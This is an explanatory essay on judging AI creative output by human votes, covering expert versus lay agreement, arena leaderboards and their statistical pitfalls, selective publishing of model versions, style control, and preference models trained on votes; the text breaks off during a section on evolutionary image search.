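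Hopkins and her four co-authors all list an affiliation with Contra, a network of freelance creative professionals that has a commercial interest in the result. On a promotional page, *Human Creativity Benchmark*, Contra pitches the network to AI labs as "the creative layer powering next gen AI". In *Introducing the Creative Arena*, it names AI labs as one of two core audiences for its voting site. If no single score can capture professional taste, labs have more reason to pay for professional judgements. The researchers have released their data so others can test the claim, but the files contain 3,174 pairwise choices, while the paper reports 5,940.

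### Letting experts decide what is creative

Psychologists have long used agreement among experts to measure creativity. In the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, each participant makes something, such as a collage or a poem. Experts in the field then separately rate how creative the works are compared with one another. They have no scoring guide and don't have to explain their ratings. If the ratings are consistent enough, the researcher averages them to score each work.

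The method assumes that a work is creative if suitable judges independently agree that it is, so the result depends heavily on who counts as suitable. In an early test, psychologists, art teachers and artists rated collages by 22 girls aged seven to eleven. The artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with the art teachers' ratings, but at only 0.44 with the psychologists'.

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, tested whether ordinary people could replace experts. They had 205 students write short science-fiction poems modelled on haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only about 0.22.

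At first sight the students were the more consistent group. Kaufman and colleagues measured consistency with coefficient alpha, a different statistic from Krippendorff's, which estimates how reliable a panel's average is. The students scored 0.935 and the poets 0.832. But a large panel can produce a reliable average even if its members are individually unreliable, because their errors cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula allows for this:

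reliability of *n* judges = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the reliability of one judge. Working backwards from the published figures gives an *r* of about 0.33 for a poet and 0.12 for a student. Ten students would reach only 0.575, and it would take about 36 to match the ten poets.

The same figures show that the students, as a group, reliably favoured different poems from the poets. Dividing the correlation between two sets of ratings by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without random error. Here that is 0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935), or about 0.24, so random error explains little of the disagreement.

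#### What an average leaves out

*Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?*, a critique of the technique, objects that it treats contested works as less creative, even though new work often divides people. Suppose five judges each give one poem a 4, and give another 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1. Both average 4, but three judges think the second poem outstanding and one thinks it worthless. The critique proposes sorting works by both the average and the spread of their ratings, and then asking why the judges of contested works disagreed.

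One of its examples is decorated Easter eggs. Artists and craftspeople judged the eggs by their beauty and by the risk of working on something so small and fragile. Priests and ethnographers cared more about tradition and generally disliked departures from it. A panel of artists alone would probably have reached a consensus, but only by leaving out other people who knew the eggs well. Sorting by the spread of ratings doesn't replace repeat ratings, because a single careless rating of 1 looks the same as a principled objection.

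### Expert and general readers of AI prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared experts with general readers in a much larger test. The researchers asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing master's programmes (MFAs), to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the author's complete works.

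Readers saw one human and one AI passage without being told which was which. They chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

The results are odds ratios, which can make a preference seem stronger than the vote shares do. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers chose the AI passage 74% of the time, those odds are 0.74/0.26 and 0.26/0.74, and the ratio is about 8.1. The table converts the ratios back into vote shares.

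| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Experts clearly preferred human writing to AI writing produced with ordinary prompts, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's prose. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its writing, though the experts' preference on quality was modest, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a closely related paper with 28 expert and 131 lay judges, reports the same reversal with somewhat larger swings. Its experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning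 and AI writing in 62% afterwards.

Experts also agreed with one another far more than general readers did. On the quality of prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. For passages written after fine-tuning, the figures were 0.67 and 0.12.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the general readers had a distinct taste and weren't choosing at random. Low kappa is compatible with that. If every reader had a 70% chance of choosing the AI passage in every pair, two readers would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The usual forms of kappa count all of that as chance agreement, because it comes from a shared leaning towards AI and not from agreement about particular passages. So general readers had a common leaning but seldom agreed on which AI passages deserved to win. Experts were almost evenly split between human and fine-tuned passages overall, but usually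 agreed on the better one in a given pair.

#### Do experts see more, or like different things?

Some evidence suggests that experts notice things other readers miss. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked people to justify their choices, lay judges mostly wrote about flow, clarity and emotional effect, often calling a passage "easier to follow". Experts discussed narrative voice, syntax, imagery and characters' inner lives. Experts also tended to reject passages that a detection program, Pangram, scored as likely AI-generated, while general readers hardly reacted to the same features. Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which may be why experts changed their minds.

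But experts may have recognised the machine's style and disliked it for that reason. Measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link between detection scores and experts' choices. The rest could come from subtler faults in the writing, or from distaste for anything that sounds like a chatbot.

High agreement among expert judges doesn't prove that they perceive quality better, because people who train together can pick up the same preferences. Kaufman and colleagues recruited their poets through a website for alumni of a poetry workshop. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts came mostly from a few prestigious programmes in one country, and they judged short imitations of literary authors, which is close to what such programmes teach. An equally close-knit group of romance editors might agree just as strongly on different winners.

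Expertise probably comes in degrees, too. Kaufman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the ratings of gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing agreed well with one another and correlated with those of experts.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could take good passages, make copies with clichés added, and ask general readers to spot the differences before choosing a favourite. If readers can't spot the clichés, experts notice more than they do. If readers spot them and still prefer the altered copies, their taste differs from the experts'. In that case an expert panel would be a poor guide to what most readers enjoy, and a literary magazine couldn't rely on a public vote to decide what it should print.

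### The label and the question

People also react to who they believe made a work. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed non-expert readers poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets. Readers correctly identified the author as human or AI only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and were more likely to think a human had written the AI's poems than the poets' poems.

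In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that a human had written the poems and another that an AI had, and they told a third group nothing. According to Nature Asia, people who believed they were reading AI poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, whoever had written them. People who were told nothing rated the AI's poems more highly than the human ones.

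Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts found the AI's simpler poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. The lay judges similarly liked prose that was easy to follow. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the poems' merits in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). He and the participants may have been judging different qualities, and both could be right, since a banal poem can be pleasant to read.

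Whether the label biases people depends on what the vote is for. If the aim is to grade the words on the page, the label biases the vote, and researchers are right to hide it. But some people think a work's creativity depends partly on how and why somebody made it, and for them the label is relevant information. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 writers after revealing to them that they had preferred AI passages. Some lost confidence in their own judgement. Others moved towards this second view and began to value writing more for its process and intention and less for the quality of the text. They may have sincerely changed their minds or been looking for a reason to reject a result they disliked, and it is hard to tell which from interviews.

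The wording of the question can affect votes as much as the label does. In the fine-tuning experiment, the same experts reading the same passages chose the AI's writing 74% of the time for style but 58% for quality. When the only question is something like "Which do you prefer?", each voter has to decide how much style should count.

### Votes on advertising ideas

For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 people in advertising, marketing and strategy to compare short pieces of AI writing for 100 brands. The researchers work for the company Springboards.ai and recruited participants through industry bodies. Sixteen models wrote consumer insights of under ten words, and campaign ideas and "wild ideas" of under 50 words. Participants saw two anonymous answers to the same brief and chose one, called a draw or skipped the pair.

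The 11,012 comparisons barely separated the models. Bradley-Terry strength scores ranged from 0.18 for DeepSeek Chat to −0.27 for the weakest model. That difference implies that the top model would beat the bottom one in only 61% of comparisons, even though the models included both GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, and some of the leading models of 2025.

The small gap may mean that newer models had not become much better at advertising ideas, at least in so few words, but it can also come from the voters. If everyone agreed on the better answer but 78% of votes were cast at random, the better model would win 22% of the votes through real judgement and another 39% by luck, for a total of 61%. The result would also be 61% if that share of practitioners always preferred one model's style and the other 39% always preferred the other's. These three cases have very different implications for an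 agency choosing a model, but they produce the same vote totals. Voters in Australia and Britain tended to favour DeepSeek Chat while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which hints at some difference in taste, but the gaps within each country were small.

#### Machines as judges

Bhat and colleagues also had three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the same pairs. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers recorded a tie unless the model chose the same answer both times. They tried three sets of instructions, one based on an agency's creative brief, one on surprise, and one on a balance of creativity and craft.

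They then compared each judge's ranking of the models with the human ranking, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.041, for Gemini judging insights with the surprise instructions, to 0.629, for Claude judging wild ideas with the balanced instructions. Bhat and colleagues conclude that machine judges can't replace human experts and are at best a coarse filter.

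The conclusion is reasonable for these machine judges, but the correlations probably make the judges look worse than they were. The human scores were so close together that some of the human ranking must be luck, and a second panel of practitioners might have ranked the models differently too. Splitting the voters into two random halves and comparing their rankings would show how well a machine judge could be expected to do. If the halves correlated at only 0.6, the best machine judge would already agree with the voters about as well as another group of people would.

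### Liking a work and finding it creative

Many of these votes didn't ask about creativity directly. Participants in Bhat and colleagues' study saw no definition of creativity and were asked to pick the answer they would choose in a real review, although the researchers write that participants judged creativity directly. A strategist might choose a familiar idea because the client would approve it.

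The Human Creativity Benchmark has a similar gap, since judges picked the output they preferred and none of the paper's three rating scales concerns originality. Contra's promotional page, though, lists "originality & creativity" as a scoring category, rated from 1 (generic) to 5 (highly original). Chakrabarty and colleagues rewarded fidelity to an existing author's style, which is a kind of skill but, as far as style goes, the opposite of novelty.

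Bhat and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that preference is only weakly related to originality. They gave the same 16 models tasks adapted from standard creativity tests, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube, and had GPT-4o score the answers for originality. The correlation between these scores and the practitioners' ranking was 0.328 for the uses task, 0.125 for imagining the consequences of strange events and 0.199 for storytelling. With only 16 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. OpenAI's o3 had the highest originality scores for uses and stories but finished in the middle of the practitioners' ranking. However, the tasks differed from advertising and GPT-4o did the scoring, and either could explain the weak relationship.

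A cleaner test would show the same pairs of works to two groups, asking one group which work they like more and the other which is more original. To compare the originality of two slogans, the second group would still need to know what other brands have already run and whether the model gives nearly the same slogan to everyone who asks.

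## Turning votes into a ranking, and how rankings mislead

Much public voting on AI's creative work takes place in arenas, websites where visitors compare two anonymous outputs and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the AI models. The best-known arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. It started with chatbots and has since added images and video. Developers advertise their models' rankings, as Microsoft AI did when it announced a new image model in *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026).

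### One vote, step by step

*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where visitors compare systems that turn written requests into music. A visitor enters a request, such as a folk song about a cat named Chamomile. A language model rejects requests that refer to real artists or copyrighted music, works out whether the visitor wants lyrics or a particular length, and finds two systems that can meet the request. The site delivers both tracks at the same time, so that a slower system isn't at a disadvantage, and hides their lengths. The visitor must play at least four seconds of each track before voting for the first, the second, "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals which systems made the tracks.

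These details affect what a vote measures. Four seconds is long enough to notice a tinny sound but not to hear whether a song develops. In *Music Arena*, a set of conference slides on the same project, Chiang, Saito and colleagues (2025) report that the median visitor listened to the first track for three times as long as the second. Visitors who pick a winner can download it, so some may pick one even when they think the tracks are tied. Some systems write their own lyrics, while GPT-4o supplied them for others at launch, so a vote for a song can partly be a vote for words the music system didn't write.

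### From votes to scores

A simple percentage of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arenas therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a positive strength π. The probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of their contests. A program finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. These strengths also predict results between models that voters never compared directly. If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four, A's strength is nine times C's, so A should beat C 90% of the time.

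Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a competitor's rating. A lead of 100 points means an expected 64% of wins, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Only differences count, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. Like scores in interactive evolution, ratings are therefore relative. If visitors to Music Arena thought every track was bad, one system would still come first.

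On 29 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst first for art images with 1,422 points and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst second with 1,418. A four-point lead means the leader should win 50.6% of votes between the two. It should win about 54% against the third-placed model and 72% against the fifteenth. A week earlier, the top two models on Arena's (2026) creative-writing list were also four points apart.

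### One score for many tastes

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single strength, so it can't represent a split in taste. Suppose 60 voters rank three posters A, B, C, while 40 rank them B, C, A. If every pair meets equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. The model therefore ranks B first, even though 60 of the 100 voters prefer A to B.

| Poster | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
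|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most voters prefer A to both of the others, but the model puts B first, about 53 points ahead of A. It predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, but B actually wins 40%. This happens because the best-fitting strengths make each poster's predicted total wins equal its actual total. When all pairs meet equally often, the ranking follows the average share of wins, and B's easy victories over C raise its average. If the site removed C, A would take the lead even though no voter's preferences had changed.

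Ranking by average wins gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that awards a candidate one point for every rival a voter places below it. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that the same thing happens when a program learns one score per output from the pooled choices of people who differ in ways its data doesn't record. Poster B may still be a sensible compromise, like the tune for the waiting room, because no voter puts it last. But a visitor would be wrong to take its first place to mean that most people prefer it.

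*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) uses a simulation to show how much a ranking can depend on who votes. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a small language model on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge both copies on 805 requests. When GPT-4o judged, the copies nearly tied, at 1,003 and 996 points. When Claude judged, the copy trained on Claude's answers led by 1,040 to 959. Pooling the votes would give that copy about 55% of them, a moderate lead that matches neither judge's results. The judges were machines, though, and the requests weren't specifically creative.

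A single score also hides differences between tasks. After studying more than four million image requests, Arena introduced separate rankings for seven kinds of image. In January 2026, the model Qwen-image-2512 was 13th overall but sixth for portraits. Photorealistic and film-like images made up about 43% of requests and 3D images about 10%, so the overall ranking gives more weight to the kinds of image visitors request most. Separate rankings help someone who wants portraits, but the portrait ranking still combines votes from people who disagree about what makes a portrait good.

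### Models that leave before the task changes

Rankings can also go wrong when models compete at different times. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million Chatbot Arena contests and found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, visitors' requests were changing. Russian requests, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

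A retired model keeps the results it earned on the old mix of requests. In a simulation with four imaginary models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues gradually shifted the contests from the first kind to the second. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three, because their wins and losses against it still counted. The simulated win rates were extreme, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second, so real distortions may be smaller.

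Bradley-Terry scores also need a chain of contests connecting every model to every other. If one set of models had competed only among themselves in 2023 and another only among themselves in 2026, nobody could calculate from the votes which set was stronger.

*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy on testing models, promises a public list of retired models and says that the scoring program reweights contests because some models appear more often than others. Reweighting can correct for that imbalance, but the ranking still lacks a retired model's results on requests it never received.

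### Votes that influence one another

The usual calculations treat each vote as independent evidence. They can be badly wrong if voters see what is already popular, as Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They invited 14,341 people to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest among eight "worlds", where people also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

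Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. In the worlds where listeners could see download counts, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among the independent listeners. The winners also differed from world to world. A song that independent listeners ranked 26th came first in one world and 40th in another. The effect was stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads. Quality still mattered, since the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere.

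More votes would not have fixed the rankings, because each new visitor could copy earlier visitors. A single chart with a million downloads could still reflect the luck of the first hundred. Salganik and colleagues could detect the problem only because they ran the same market eight times, which can't be done with a real chart.

Arenas reduce this influence by hiding the models' names until after the vote, though some voters have been able to see them. Arena's video contests originally took place on Discord, a chat service, where several people could vote on the same pair and the names appeared after two votes. The ranking used only votes cast before the names appeared, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the contests later moved to Arena's own website, where only the person who wrote the request could vote.

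People can also get around anonymity. Bansal and Maini showed that a user could ask a chatbot which model it was before voting. Arena now filters out contests in which a model reveals its identity, and since September 2025 it has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The second filter should catch people who click at random. For creative work, it might also remove votes from people with consistent but rare taste, depending on how the site defines "unusual".

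### How many votes a ranking needs

Even honest, independent votes contain luck. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether voters really prefer one of two models. A standard test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the better model's true share of votes is 0.5 + δ, the number of votes needed is approximately

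*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²)

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference between the models quadruples the number of votes needed. The last row of the table uses the four-point gap at the top of the art ranking.

| True share of votes | Elo lead | Votes for an 80% chance of detection | Votes for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
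| 60% | 70 | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 50.6% | 4 | 59,000 | 79,000 |

These figures are for direct contests between two models. An arena can use fewer votes because each model's results against other opponents also provide evidence, provided the Bradley-Terry model fits. But votes from the same person tend to be alike. If everyone casts ten votes and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.1, the site needs 1.9 times as many votes, or about 9,300 instead of 4,900.

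Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied this kind of calculation to existing votes. In 14.2% of comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of votes on AI-generated images, the winner received no more than 60% of the votes. The same was true of 17.6% of Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 votes, and of 41% of comparisons in an arena for computer code. Detecting differences this small takes hundreds or thousands of votes. Lee concludes that when a preference test finds no significant difference, the reason is often too few votes, so researchers shouldn't report that the models are equally good.

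Lee advises researchers to run a small trial first and use the result to estimate how many votes they need. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that a full test needs about 731. But with only 50 votes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%, so the estimate of 731 is unreliable. It would be safer to decide in advance the smallest difference that matters. A designer choosing between two image generators may not care about a 51% win rate, and so would not need enough votes to detect one.

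Lee also recommends a fixed set of prompts, arguing that it makes differences easier to detect. But among the well-sampled pairs he reports, the typical winning margin was slightly smaller on a fixed set of chat questions than in Chatbot Arena. A fixed set also has a drawback for creative work, because a model that is good at the twenty chosen story ideas may be poor at others.

Small samples are a particular problem at the top of a ranking, because a model can get there by luck. A December 2025 leaderboard in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) ranked a Baidu model first with 1,503 points from only 179 votes. The margin of error was 47 points, and the model's true rank could have been anywhere from first to 38th. Arena now publishes such a range beside each rank.

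### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can increase the chance of a lucky score by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena allowed this. In the three months before Llama 4's release in April 2025, Meta tested 27 versions under anonymous names and Google tested ten. The researchers found none from universities.

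They simulated the effect by giving a developer's versions a range of scores around an average of 1,200 and selecting the highest. The paper's summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions, but its detailed account puts it at about 50 points from 20. The size of the gain depends almost entirely on the assumed spread of scores between versions. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 is 1.87 above, so the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

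The researchers also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of an image-reading model called Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The results show that ordinary luck can move a model several places, and a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from that luck. They don't show that the site measured anything incorrectly, because the margins of error overlapped in both cases.

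Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

#### The operators' reply

Arena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary and unrelated to the real site. It estimated that a developer who tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain only about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. It added that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test under them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

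The two sides are partly measuring different things. With 3,000 votes, luck typically moves a score by about six points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would gain roughly 14, close to Arena's estimate of 11. Singh and colleagues' simulation also includes real differences between versions, which don't disappear with more votes. Arena considers this part of the gain legitimate, because a good test should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the version with the most votes is also the best for users. But if developers find the version that appeals most to arena visitors in particular, new votes from similar visitors will keep it in the lead.

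#### What changed afterwards

Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before release, the site has marked its score as "preliminary" until it collects enough votes cast after release. The new votes help correct for luck in the earlier testing. Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to limit private versions, suggesting three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let developers test several versions and receive the results privately, and a later version of the policy does too. A developer can therefore still choose the most popular version without revealing how many it tried.

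### Length, formatting and polish

One of Meta's entries, a version of Llama 4 chosen for popularity, reached second place. It gave expressive answers full of emoji, and users noticed that the public release did not, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

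Voters may like longer answers, headings, bullet points or a friendly tone whether or not the content is better. Arena's correction for this, called style control, adds such features to the Bradley-Terry calculation. With length as the only feature, the formula becomes

log-odds that A wins = *s*_A − *s*_B + γ × (length of A − length of B)

Here *s* is the logarithm of a model's strength, and the program estimates γ, the advantage of extra length, from the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of contests overall, but only 55% when its answers are the same length as B's. The correction attributes the difference to length and cuts A's lead from 70 points to 35.

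The same method works well for features that clearly have nothing to do with quality. In May 2026, Arena found that voters in one type of contest favoured whichever model appeared on the left, and it added a term to remove the advantage. In a story, however, length and style can be part of what makes it good. A longer story may have room for a better plot, and a model with more ideas may write longer stories. We can't tell from the votes alone whether readers liked the length or the ideas, so the correction might penalise a model for having more ideas.

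There is little evidence that style control works for creative tasks. The nearest evidence is from web search, where Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently than in ordinary chat. It went back to uncorrected scores for search while it investigated. A γ estimated from all kinds of chat could be just as unsuitable for poems, where readers may object to bullet points they would welcome in a travel plan. For pictures, the equivalent features might be sharpness or bright colours, which are harder to separate from the work itself.

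Randomly varying one feature would give better evidence than correcting for it afterwards. A researcher could show some readers a full story and others a version that an editor had shortened without removing any events, then compare how often each version beat the same rival. For music, an easier first check would be to use the listening times that Music Arena records. If a system wins mostly among people who heard a few seconds but loses among those who played both tracks to the end, some listeners are probably voting for its polish rather than its music. People who listen to the end may have different tastes from those who don't, so a firm answer would require assigning listening times at random.

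## Replacing the voter with a formula or a learned model

Arenas need a person to look at every pair. For almost a century, researchers have tried to replace that person with a calculation, first with fixed formulas for beauty and more recently with models trained on votes. If evolution uses such a score as its fitness measure, it can run overnight without tiring anyone, but it may produce pictures that score well but that people don't like.

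### Formulas for beauty

A formal aesthetic measure is a fixed formula meant to score beauty. The mathematician George Birkhoff proposed the best-known one in his 1933 book *Aesthetic Measure*:

*M* = *O* / *C*

Here *O* is order and *C* is complexity. For a polygon, *C* is the number of different straight lines that its sides lie on, and *O* is the sum of points for features such as symmetry. A square resting on one side gets one point for mirror symmetry, one for balance, two for rotational symmetry and two for having only horizontal and vertical sides. Its score is 6/4 = 1.5. A longer rectangle loses a point for rotational symmetry and scores 1.25.

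The square came first among the 90 polygons that Birkhoff scored, so an evolutionary search that applied his formula to them would settle on plain squares. The formula divides order by complexity, which would have a similar effect on pictures. Removing a detail raises the score unless the detail added enough order to offset its complexity, so the formula favours a few symmetrical shapes on an empty background.

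JPEG file size is another measure of a picture's complexity, because the format needs few bytes for smooth areas and many for fine detail. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) used small file size as a fitness score to test its search method, not as a theory of beauty. One algorithm cut the smallest files to 18.3 kilobytes, compared with 66.9 for random sampling, but many of its pictures left out important parts of the prompt.

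A formula that rewards small image files would give its highest score to a blank canvas. Rewarding large files instead would favour something like television static. Rewarding a size in between doesn't help much either, because a blank wall with a strip of static down one side can take up as many bytes as a portrait.

### Evolving art with and without people

A scorer trained on human ratings should be less likely to give a blank canvas a high score. Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, compared such a scorer with live human ratings. Their generator was a creative adversarial network, a variant of the GAN. It trained on 81,444 artworks in 27 styles and learned to make images that its discriminator classified as art but couldn't easily assign to one style.

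The genotype was a list of 100 numbers, and each run had 15 images and 25 generations. In the automatic runs, fitness came from NIMA, a neural network trained on photographs rated by hobby photographers. In the collaborative run, five people rated every image from 1 to 10 and the program averaged their scores. Both methods started from the same images, and fitness rose in both.

Hall and Yaman then asked 31 other people to compare ten of the best images from each method with random images from the generator. These judges chose the automatically evolved images 49% of the time, no better than chance, and the collaboratively evolved ones 60%. The automatic search had drifted towards blurred pictures with vague shapes, while the human-guided run produced sharper outlines and more varied colours.

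The human advantage is modest and comes from a single human-guided run and ten pairs of pictures. Judges never compared the two evolved sets directly. Both methods also used NIMA for mutation, trying 100 successive random changes to an image and keeping those that raised its NIMA score. That probably made little difference, since judges preferred images changed this way only 51% of the time.

NIMA was trained on photographs, but Hall and Yaman applied it to images closer to abstract paintings, which may explain much of its failure. Votes on generated pictures are more suitable training data.

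### Training a model on votes

A learned preference model takes a prompt and a picture and outputs one number, *r*. To train it, researchers collect pairs in which somebody chose a winner, and adjust the network to reduce

loss = −log σ(*r*_winner − *r*_loser)

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) converts the difference in scores into the predicted probability of the actual choice. If the model gives both pictures the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner is two points ahead, the loss is only 0.13. If it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the network much more.

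This is the Bradley-Terry model again, except that a network calculates each picture's strength from the picture itself, so it can score pictures nobody has voted on. Like an arena's ranking, it hides splits in taste. If 60% of voters strongly prefer one picture and 40% strongly prefer the other, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by only about 0.41.

The best-known early models for images date from 2023. PickScore and HPSv2 (version 2 of the Human Preference Score) are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices, while ImageReward uses a similar model, BLIP (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*). HPSv3 followed in 2025.

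The latest in that series is *HPSv3++* (2026). In a test on 100 prompts, 12 people compared pictures from two copies of an image generator, one trained to raise its HPSv3 score and the other its HPSv3++ score. They preferred the pictures from the HPSv3++ copy 77.5% of the time. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort, a model trained on about five million votes that visitors to Arena cast between April 2025 and June 2026.

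### Predicting which story readers will like

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses votes on fiction from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Raw upvotes are misleading because a story posted early has longer to collect them. The researchers therefore paired two stories only when the one with more upvotes had also appeared later. They also required each story to have at least ten upvotes and the two totals to be clearly different. Longer stories had won 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 pairs of newer stories for testing.

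The filtering helped more than extra data. A small model trained on 1.03 million pairs without the correction for length levelled off at 70% agreement with readers and mostly picked the longer story.

The best models trained on the filtered pairs picked the story with more upvotes 78% of the time. Among general-purpose language models given only instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73%, and GPT-4.1 reached 70%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the gap may have changed. When Fein and colleagues trained models to write out their reasons before choosing, agreement with the votes fell to 72%.

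These figures are for stories written by people and ranked by Reddit's readers. In a harder test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained model picked the best and worst of each 64. Crowd workers preferred its best picks to its worst only 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues say this confirms that the model generalises, but the support is weak, since each pair of stories should have been as far apart in quality as any in the batch.

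They also tested the model on five other collections of judgements about writing, most of it by AI. Its choices matched the judges' 67% of the time on one collection and between 47% and 54% of the time on the other four, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers read a sample of winning Reddit stories and noticed many twists, jokes and clever punchlines. A model that has learned to reward these may have little basis for choosing between 64 similar stories by a chatbot.

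### Selecting for a predicted vote

Guiding a search is harder for a preference model than passing a test. Jajal and colleagues evolved pictures from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. With the prompt and settings fixed, the starting noise determines the picture, so the noise can serve as the genotype while the generator stays unchanged.

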